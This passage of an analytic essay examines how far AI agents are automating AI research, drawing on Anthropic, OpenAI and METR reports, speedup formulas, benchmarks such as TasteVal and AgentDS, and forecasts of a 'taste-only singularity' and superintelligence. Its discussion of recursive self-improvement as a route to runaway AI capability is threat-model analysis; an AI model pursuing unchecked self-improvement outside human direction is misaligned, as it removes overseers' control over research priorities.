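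OpenAI divides the work similarly. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

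OpenAI's best-known example is its report that GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model of July 2026, post-trained a smaller model called Luna on its own. According to The Decoder, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" that told it to find the right training configurations, pick suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running. These are all implementation tasks, though probably difficult ones on a large company's systems. The training script already existed, and these instructions didn't include deciding what Luna should learn. OpenAI also rated Sol below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

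According to Kanke's summary of METR's 2026 risk assessment, METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This is the broadest evidence that people still choose the directions, because it doesn't rely on one company's description of itself. However, people can formally control an agenda while agents propose most of the options, and a meeting to choose among those options would look much the same as if staff had written them.

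Agents have also changed how people spend their time. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and employees come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Claude now also reviews every proposed code change, and Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website.

### Counts of code and completed tasks

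As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. No company would have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so Claude saved much less than four years of work.

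Success rates are more informative because they include failures. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which Anthropic defines as problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Engineers who trust an agent more will give it harder problems, which lowers the rate, but they also learn which problems not to give it, which raises the rate.

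In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) added estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

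These rates help show what OpenAI means by a research intern. Its definition includes tasks that take a few days, yet agents failed or needed help about two thirds of the time on tasks that fit into one working day. Both can be true because an intern can be capable of such tasks without doing them reliably, and a human intern would also get help.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Some implementation is therefore still hard for agents, and the size of any gap between how well they implement and how well they choose research directions depends on which implementation tasks the comparison uses.

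Nearly all these figures come from two companies with unusually large budgets. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users of coding agents spend up to $23,000 a day. A university group with the same models but far less money might get much less from them.

### Measured time and people's own estimates

The easiest way to find out how much faster researchers work with AI is to ask them, since lines of code and success rates don't measure this. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

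In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected speed to rise more than value. For example, a researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but the nine extra charts may not be worth much. METR also gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported, including lower estimates from its own staff.

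People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their speed. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR was extending the trial late that year (METR, 2025).

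The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because the models were far less capable then and the developers knew their code unusually well. The error in the developers' estimates is more likely to have persisted, because waiting for an agent may feel quicker than typing, however long it takes, and people rarely find out how long the task would have taken without help.

Such trials become harder to run as agents improve. A researcher who relies on agents may refuse to do the most tedious tasks without them, and if the trial leaves those tasks out, agents will look less useful than they are. The 2025 trial measured software development, in which someone had already decided what the program should do. Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave randomly chosen machine-learning researchers 2026 agents and compared the results of whole projects, so claims about how much faster research groups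 work still depend on estimates.

Other researchers have criticised Anthropic's use of these surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure and asks for an outside party to survey employees, managers and leaders. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

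### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve instead of studying how individuals work. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks, a small team studied test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

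*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz also reports Anthropic's own estimate of at least 1.5 times, from the September safety report on Claude Opus 5.5.

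METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in progress to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half when the computing power used for experiments counts as a separate cause. The disagreement is partly about accounting. If agents let each researcher write more experiments, Anthropic has good reason to buy more processors to run them, and one could credit the resulting speedup to either the processors or the agents.

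Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

Even a precise estimate of the pace of improvement would be weak evidence about research taste, because the pace depends on the whole process, from choosing a question to training the final model. It could double because people chose every direction and agents carried them out faster, or because agents had begun to suggest better directions. The figures are also based mostly on benchmarks with clear answers.

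### Judgment within a research session

Anthropic's comparison of models' suggested next steps with researchers' own is the most direct evidence about judgment from daily work. At moments just before a researcher took a detour, Mythos Preview's suggestions won 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But at 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

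Together the two results allow a rough calculation. If detours make up a share *p* of all such decisions and the rest are strong, the model wins

0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

of the time. This reaches 50% only when *p* is about 0.68. So the model would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong at about two thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely for experienced people. The calculation is crude, because it ignores all the ordinary decisions in between, and the judge was another copy of Claude. The test also covers experiment design within a session, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing, and not the choice of research direction.

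Agents did better when they could try many things. In a project from April 2026, Anthropic asked whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing. Two people working normal hours would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models. The agents' success resembles the pattern on TasteVal, where models did well when frequent scores let them correct poor choices.

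### Teams and unaided agents in AgentDS

Company accounts rarely include a comparison with agents working alone. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides one from data science. It reports a competition with 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting which patients will return to hospital or how long food will stay fresh. All the challenges were specified tasks, so the competition tested approach choice, experiment design and implementation.

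Twenty-nine teams totaling 80 people competed for ten days in October 2025. They could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 entries per challenge. After the competition, Luo and colleagues tested newer AI systems on the challenges without human help. Some were agents that had ten minutes per challenge to write, run and revise code. Others were models that wrote one program per challenge without seeing any results.

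A team's score on a challenge depends on its rank among the *n* teams that entered it:

score = (*n* + 1 − rank) ÷ *n*

The winner gets 1, and a team that skips the challenge gets 0. The overall score is the average across the six industries. The table shows where some of the AI entries would have placed.

| AI entry | Way of working | Overall score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphMind (Claude Opus 4.7) | Agent, ten minutes | 0.510 | 9th |
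| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | Agent, ten minutes | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 | One program | 0.415 | 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One program | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI (Claude Opus 4.7) | Agent, ten minutes | 0.382 | 11th |
| GPT-4o | One program | 0.183 | 14th |

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone. The best teams in their competition did beat the AI systems working alone. But every team was free to use AI, so without a group of people working without it, the competition can't measure how much AI improved the teams' results.

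The difference in time limits is a more serious problem for the comparison. The teams had ten days, while the agents had ten minutes per challenge, or under three hours for all 17. The agents might have found better methods with more time. The comparison shows how well agents do in a quick, unaided attempt, but it doesn't show that people have judgment that agents lack.

The ranks, however, make the AI entries look better than they were. The median team scored 0.156, and a team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the rest would have scored 0.167. Many teams must therefore have entered only a few challenges, which put them below any system that entered them all. The score is a better guide than the rank. The average entrant in a challenge scores just over 0.5, so MorphMind, at 0.510, was about average.

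Luo and colleagues also designed the challenges to reward industry knowledge. They generated the data themselves and moved some of the information that determines the answer into images, documents or other files. They then checked that a standard method using only the main table did poorly. This is a fair way to test whether agents look beyond the obvious data, but it probably makes human expertise more valuable than it would be on a typical problem.

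Despite these limits, the way the teams worked is informative. Several tried to let agents run on their own, then switched to guiding them step by step. People worked out why a model was failing, added rules based on their knowledge of the field and judged which model would perform well on new data. AI tools sped up the coding and the trials. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same division of work, but these teams were competing for a prize and several had tried the alternative. They used tools from late 2025, though, and might have chosen differently a year later.

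### Why people may keep the choice of direction

People may still set research agendas because agents would do it badly, because someone has to answer for the result, or because people have always done it. Any of these reasons would lead to what METR found at the four companies.

Accountability probably matters most for large commitments. A manager who reserves a big cluster for a month has to justify the decision if the project fails, even if an agent recommended it. Coding mistakes are easier to fix, because tests catch many of them and an engineer can undo the rest. That may be part of why companies handed over coding first, in addition to agents being better at it.

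Habit seems a weaker explanation, since people at Anthropic went from writing almost all of the company's code to writing less than a fifth of it in about 15 months. But habit could last longer in choosing research directions, because judging whether an agent has picked a good one takes longer than the hour an engineer needs to see that its code works.

Companies also benefit from presenting the division of work in certain ways. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic published its account while preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industry-wide pause. Evidence that AI is rapidly speeding up research could help with both aims, and saying that people still make the important decisions reassures customers and regulators. These incentives explain why both points feature so prominently, but they don't make the accounts false.

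A company's safety rules can give it a reason to report a smaller speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is met if progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, the company called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR was able to read, called a speedup above 2 plausible. METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By early November, Anthropic's filing for its share sale stated that the company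 "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes the company had already met it.

A company could test whether agents choose worse directions than its staff do by asking the agents to record a recommendation before each planning decision. Where the agents and staff disagreed, the company could fund some of each side's choices and compare the results a few months later. Anthropic's test of next steps resembles this on a small scale, but a judge model only estimated which steps would have been better, and nobody carried out Claude's suggestions.

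## How much research speeds up if only implementation is automated

At the companies that have described their work, people still choose the research directions and agents do much of the implementation. This limits how much research can speed up, because the work people still do takes as long as before.

### The basic limit

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six for implementation and four for everything else, such as choosing a question, designing experiments and interpreting the results. If agents make implementation ten times faster, the six weeks shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 weeks, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast.

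More generally, let implementation take a share *f* of the time and become *s* times faster. The other work still takes 1 − *f* of the old time, and implementation now takes *f* ÷ *s*, so

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

This formula is called Amdahl's law. With *f* = 0.6 and *s* = 10, it gives a speedup of 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. If implementation took no time at all, the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. A second tenfold improvement in implementation would cut the project only from 4.6 weeks to 4.06. Halving the time for the other work instead would cut it to 2.6 weeks.

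The formula can also be used to check reported gains. The median respondent in Anthropic's staff survey estimated a fourfold gain in output. If agents had produced this gain only by making implementation ten times faster, implementation would previously have taken 83% of the time. If they had made implementation instant, it would have taken 75%. If implementation took less than 75% of the time, then agents also helped with other stages, people changed how they worked, or the estimate was too high.

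### More attempts and less careful choices

The formula assumes that people do the same projects in the same way, only faster. But faster implementation can change how carefully researchers should choose projects. In an invented example, a researcher can spend four weeks choosing and planning, which gives an idea a 30% chance of working, or two days, which gives it a 10% chance. Implementation takes six weeks without agents.

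| Way of working | Weeks per attempt | Average weeks per success |
|---|---|---|
| Careful choice, no agents | 10 | 33 |
| Quick choice, no agents | 6.4 | 64 |
| Careful choice, implementation ten times faster | 4.6 | 15 |
| Quick choice, implementation ten times faster | 1 | 10 |

Careful choice is clearly better without agents, but quick choice is better with them, and the researcher then succeeds 3.3 times as often as before, which is above the supposed limit of 2.5. Agents can also build tools that make it easier to choose well. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* suggests programs that show more clearly what is happening in a training run, and notes that these help most when a researcher's taste falls short of the best.

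However, the quick method needs ten attempts per success instead of about three, and each attempt uses a processor. Suppose that two of the six weeks of implementation are spent waiting for training runs, which agents can't shorten. A success then takes 21 weeks with careful choice and 28 with quick choice. Careful choice is again faster, and the total speedup is only about 1.6 times. The researcher could run several attempts at once, but only with more processors.

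### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Tadepalli uses one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes the work of both people and AI:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs start at 1. In this function, extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, although it takes more and more of it. For comparison, a function with the same weights but much harder substitution is

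progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

This has the same form as the speedup formula, with labour as the part that gets faster.

| Change in inputs | Progress, easier substitution | Progress, harder substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited labour | No limit | 2.2 |
| Twice the compute | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times the labour and twice the compute | 4.8 | 3.6 |

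The first function seems reasonable for moderate changes but not for extreme ones. It implies that a thousand times the labour would bring 45 times the progress on the same processors, which is hard to believe if every idea has to be tested on them.

Research taste works roughly like extra compute here, because TasteVal measures it as a saving in processor time. If compute is harder to replace with labour, automating the coding makes taste more valuable. In that case, doubling taste raises progress by 29% before agents speed up the coding and by 80% afterwards.

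Companies can increase their computing power. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes serving customers as well as research.

Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic's acceleration relies on such growth. If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company buys *K* times the research compute to match, progress also becomes *K* times as fast. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, based on the exponents in the first function. Taking 55% of the 80% that METR credited to AI leaves 44% for AI itself.

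### Algorithmic progress with and without more compute

Faster research matters most if models improve through better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing the same post, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

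Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two remarks are compatible, because a company may need less compute to train a given model but still need a great deal to find out which algorithms work.

Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measured, when projected to the largest runs, to two changes of this kind: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Such progress might slow if companies stopped enlarging their training runs, no matter how many ideas their agents tested. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers this a central question in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone.

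Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but small, and uses made-up numbers to explain why. In the example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and matching it with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The error stays modest because compute grows little in the short time between comparisons. Davidson is guessing at how companies make these comparisons, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

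### Coding and taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when that will happen, the model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, then adjusts for changes in computing power, labour and AI's own contribution to research.

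The second stage ends when an AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself, possibly to the point of superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means an AI that, at virtually all mental tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional.

Better coding helps less and less along this path because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better research taste keeps helping because it makes each experiment more valuable. If taste improves fast enough, it can by itself make each doubling of AI capability come sooner than the last, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

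Whether there is an explosion or a slowdown depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and a fairly small difference in how fast taste improves can change the outcome. Suppose that after each doubling of capability, the next one needs 1.5 times as much research. If each doubling also makes taste 1.8 times as good, the next takes 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or 83%, as long. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 10 months and 8.3 months. If taste became only 1.2 times as good each time, they would take 15 months and almost 19.

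The forecasters' other work still treats computing power as important. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

The forecasters warn that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, trusts its arrival dates for the earlier stages more than its estimates of how fast the later ones will go. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input, which governs how quickly task lengths grow, can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate taste from engineering, so it can't show what happens if one lags the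 other.

### TasteVal's growth rate in the forecast

Forecasters had relied on expert judgment to estimate how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn instead used the rate they measured on TasteVal. Because the AI Futures Model relates taste to general ability, they first compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 had implied a doubling about every 8 points. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulations.

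| Result | With Kokotajlo's rate | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that taste improves as quickly in research at leading companies as it does on TasteVal, although those companies run much larger experiments, many at once, and seldom get quick, reliable scores. They also assume that the rate of improvement since December 2025 will continue throughout the forecast, and that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. All the other inputs are Kokotajlo's.

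The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. That interval includes Kokotajlo's 8, so the data are compatible with almost no change to the forecast. Before GPT-5.2, the rate was 15.7 points per doubling, and a return to it would make a taste-only singularity less likely than Kokotajlo assumed.

The assumption about choosing problems is probably the weakest. In Hall and Myers's test on political economy, newer models improved far more at designing studies than at choosing important questions. If the same is true of machine learning, the effect on the forecast is an upper bound, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. They also give reasons why taste might improve faster than they measured, such as that companies may not yet be training models specifically for it and that its benefit may grow faster when many experiments run at once.

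A second calculation by Jaffe and Sherburn shows what happens when people keep part of the work. It uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. The paper estimates that this would require each extra ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. Reported gains from AI suggest about 9%, but Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on this number, because studies of AI's benefits rarely relate those benefits to changes in capability.

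That 9% leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add TasteVal's rate to the model. If AI directs every experiment and nothing is spent on human researchers, progress then sustains itself for most plausible values of the model's other main unknown, the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So even rapid gains in experimental taste may not be enough for self-sustaining progress while people still do a substantial part of the research.

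### Whether shallow improvements run out

All these calculations assume that agents will keep finding improvements at a steady or rising rate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this by comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and people have to climb for the rest. A new generation of models can reach a higher branch, so progress jumps after each release and then slows.

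In this picture, a single speedup factor for agents is misleading, because an agent may match a person for the first month of work on a problem and add little afterwards. A second agent adds less than a second person would, because the first agent has already made the improvements that either agent could find. On a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match about a month of professional effort on optimisation problems.

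The main example is the NanoGPT speedrun, where 77 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model during training. It cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Another person borrowed a pattern of connections from image-processing networks and saved 8%. Of two improvements made with AI, one replaced loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and the other merged two processor operations and saved about 0.9%.

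The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Muon arrived in 2024, when there was much more time left to save. Agents at Prime Intellect have since beaten the contest's human baseline, although by searching through training configurations. On TasteVal, too, the best models combined known methods, as the experts did. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

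Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that agents are good at improving one measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. It attributes over 90% of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. OpenAI's recent models may show how little one measure can reveal. METR estimates, according to Radar Digital, that the company's pretraining loss (prediction error before later stages of training) has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the models' measured capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers don't yet agree on why.

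Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to continue between releases. New AI models arrive often, and each human discovery gives agents something new to refine. It then makes sense to spend on agents first and return to human researchers when the agents' gains shrink. *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a commentary on their note, adds that most models that predict an intelligence explosion assume AI does all of the research. Diminishing returns in experiments with today's agents could therefore be weak evidence of what would happen once research no longer needed people.

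## Whether the gap is real or comes from how it is measured

Forecasters who treat coding and research taste as separate skills assume agents are better at one than the other. Hardly any studies have measured both skills in the same models, against the same people and with the same kind of score. Part of the gap could therefore come from how researchers measure it.

### How measurement could create a gap

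Programs usually score implementation, while people usually judge the choice of research direction, and people often disagree with each other. When Baig and colleagues first asked researchers to compare safety proposals, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. Two researchers would agree that often if one proposal in each pair were better and each researcher independently picked it 62% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). Under those assumptions, a model that always picked the better proposal would match any one researcher only 62% of the time, so its score would understate its judgment.

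Noise of this kind can't explain the whole gap. On the final set of pairs, estimated agreement was 77%, so by the same arithmetic a perfect judge would score 87%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 60%.

Sometimes the human standard that models are scored against is itself weak. Trehan and Chopra asked eight models to choose between the next step a paper's authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the authors' option in both orders, and the models did so for 45% to 67.5% of the pairs. But when ten people tried some of the same pairs, only 61% of their choices matched the authors'.

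Trehan and Chopra don't compare the two figures directly, because each person saw a pair in only one order. The figures can be roughly converted, since a choice that flips with the order matches the authors' choice half the time. After conversion, the models score between the mid-50s and about 75%, with the people somewhere in the middle. A crude rule that picked whichever option more closely resembled the project's description would have scored 80%. Nobody carried out either option, so a choice that differs from the authors' isn't necessarily a mistake.

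The choice of human comparison matters just as much. On RE-Bench, Google DeepMind counts the best of 16 attempts by an agent. If an agent and a person were equally good, the best of 16 agent attempts would beat a single human attempt about 94% of the time. TasteVal instead takes the best of about three human attempts and averages the model's. If the model and the people were equally good, one model attempt would beat all three human attempts only a quarter of the time. Other studies compare agents with competition winners or a leading scholar's most cited papers, and an average researcher would also compare poorly with those.

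Several of the best-known results on judgment also come from old models. The 2025 study in which people carried out a model's ideas used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. On TasteVal, GPT-5 was far less efficient than the best experts, but Claude Opus 5.5, released about a year later, was ahead of them. Outside researchers can't always test the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Claude Fable 5 for their shadow evaluations because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

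A poor scaffold can make an agent seem to have poor judgment. With the same models, Du and Chung's Station recovered about four times as many of a paper's findings as a team of agents in Codex. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators before the shadow evaluations, and two thirds said the scaffold might explain a failed run. The agents in those evaluations also had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had no answer, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result.

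TasteVal is the best evidence for the sceptical view that the gap comes from how it is measured, because it scores experiment design automatically and finds that the best model outscores the experts. A sceptic could reasonably expect other supposed weaknesses to disappear under equally careful measurement.

### Failures that recur when the code works

One reason to think the gap is real is that agents in the shadow evaluations completed all the engineering and still produced papers that experts rejected. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures in two earlier trial runs and in the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. When they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of the trial runs and asked it to improve the scaffold, it read too much into a single run and made sweeping changes that missed the main problems, much as the agents had done in their research.

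The length of the projects probably wasn't the obstacle, because a similar setup with an older model built and published an iPhone app on its own in an earlier experiment by the same group. Other groups have also seen agents settle too early on one approach, including GPT-5 on Kaggle competitions and several models on Nokia's search problem. Unrelated flaws in scaffolds are unlikely to keep producing the same behaviour.

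In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use later outcomes instead of disputed human judgment to determine which choice was better. They searched records of agents' work for forks, points where an agent could have taken either of two directions. At some forks, two attempts at the same task had been equivalent until then, but one later succeeded and the other failed. At others, a single agent took a wrong direction, ran into trouble and switched. A model sees the record up to the fork and has to pick the direction that turned out better. Of the 502 questions, 112 come from machine-learning research and the rest from software engineering.

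Pan and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model gives it again when the order of the options is reversed. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the two fields. The models averaged 62.3% on questions where a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0% on questions that only further work could settle. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score changed by 0.2 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

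Random guessing would score 25% under the two-order rule, but a model that picked the same option in both orders, even for no good reason, would score about 50%. The 59.7% score is therefore less impressive than a comparison with 25% suggests.

The questions are not a fair sample of research decisions. Pan and colleagues dropped any question that all their judge models could answer from the wording of the two options alone, which removes many easy cases. Some of the remaining questions come from moments when an agent is known to have gone wrong, so a similar model may well repeat the error. The study also mainly compares models with chance, and human researchers might do badly too when the decisive evidence appears only much later. The results are good evidence that models misjudge hard research decisions, but they don't show that people would do much better.

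Agents may be worse at choosing directions because they are trained on quickly checked tasks and get little practice at choosing. The gap would then be real, but this explanation suggests that it could close. Pan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the reasoning of a teacher that knew which direction had worked. The trained model then chose better directions on unseen tasks and solved more software problems.

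AI reviewers might provide another training signal, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted their drafts in the shadow evaluations. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

### Whether the chasm is growing

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their shadow evaluations support the claim that there is a gap. To show that it is growing, they would need to give successive models the same open-ended questions. So far they have results for only two questions and a few models.

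Hall and Myers's test on political economy gives some support to the idea that the gap is growing, because newer models improved much more at designing studies than at choosing important questions. TasteVal suggests otherwise. On the four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn ran both with and without a visible score, the compute multiplier rose eightfold from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 when the models could see their scores, and more than ninefold when they couldn't. The uncertainty is large, and even the hidden-score tasks had a fixed goal. But if agents were improving only where they get quick feedback, the multiplier should have risen much less when scores were hidden.

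Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all took part in the shadow evaluations, so the claim and its main evidence come from overlapping teams. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core members are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They also report that they disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or a failure to revise an early belief.

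### The dispute over what TasteVal measures

Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking problems, but they say TasteVal tests only the experimental part of taste. The computer scientists David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have disputed the definition, and Hadfield-Menell describes the benchmark as metric optimisation.

The tasks fit that description in several ways. The Researcher has one number to improve, and scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. The winning submissions adapt or combine existing methods. TasteVal also starts after someone has chosen the direction, and Trehan and Chopra think taste matters especially in making that choice.

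But optimising a metric can take a lot of judgment. Blind trial and error does badly on TasteVal because it wastes computing time. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working submission, and the experts matched o1's results with about 7% of its computing time. The experts were optimising the same metric, and they also had to decide which experiment to run next and how to interpret the last one. Much of what machine-learning researchers do is metric optimisation in this sense.

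Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of the criticism in their paper. They write that progress on their tasks has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization". They rated their tasks on METR's list of 16 factors that make work messy, such as the lack of a clear signal of progress. Their tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR tasks. However, they did the rating themselves, and they say that some of the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

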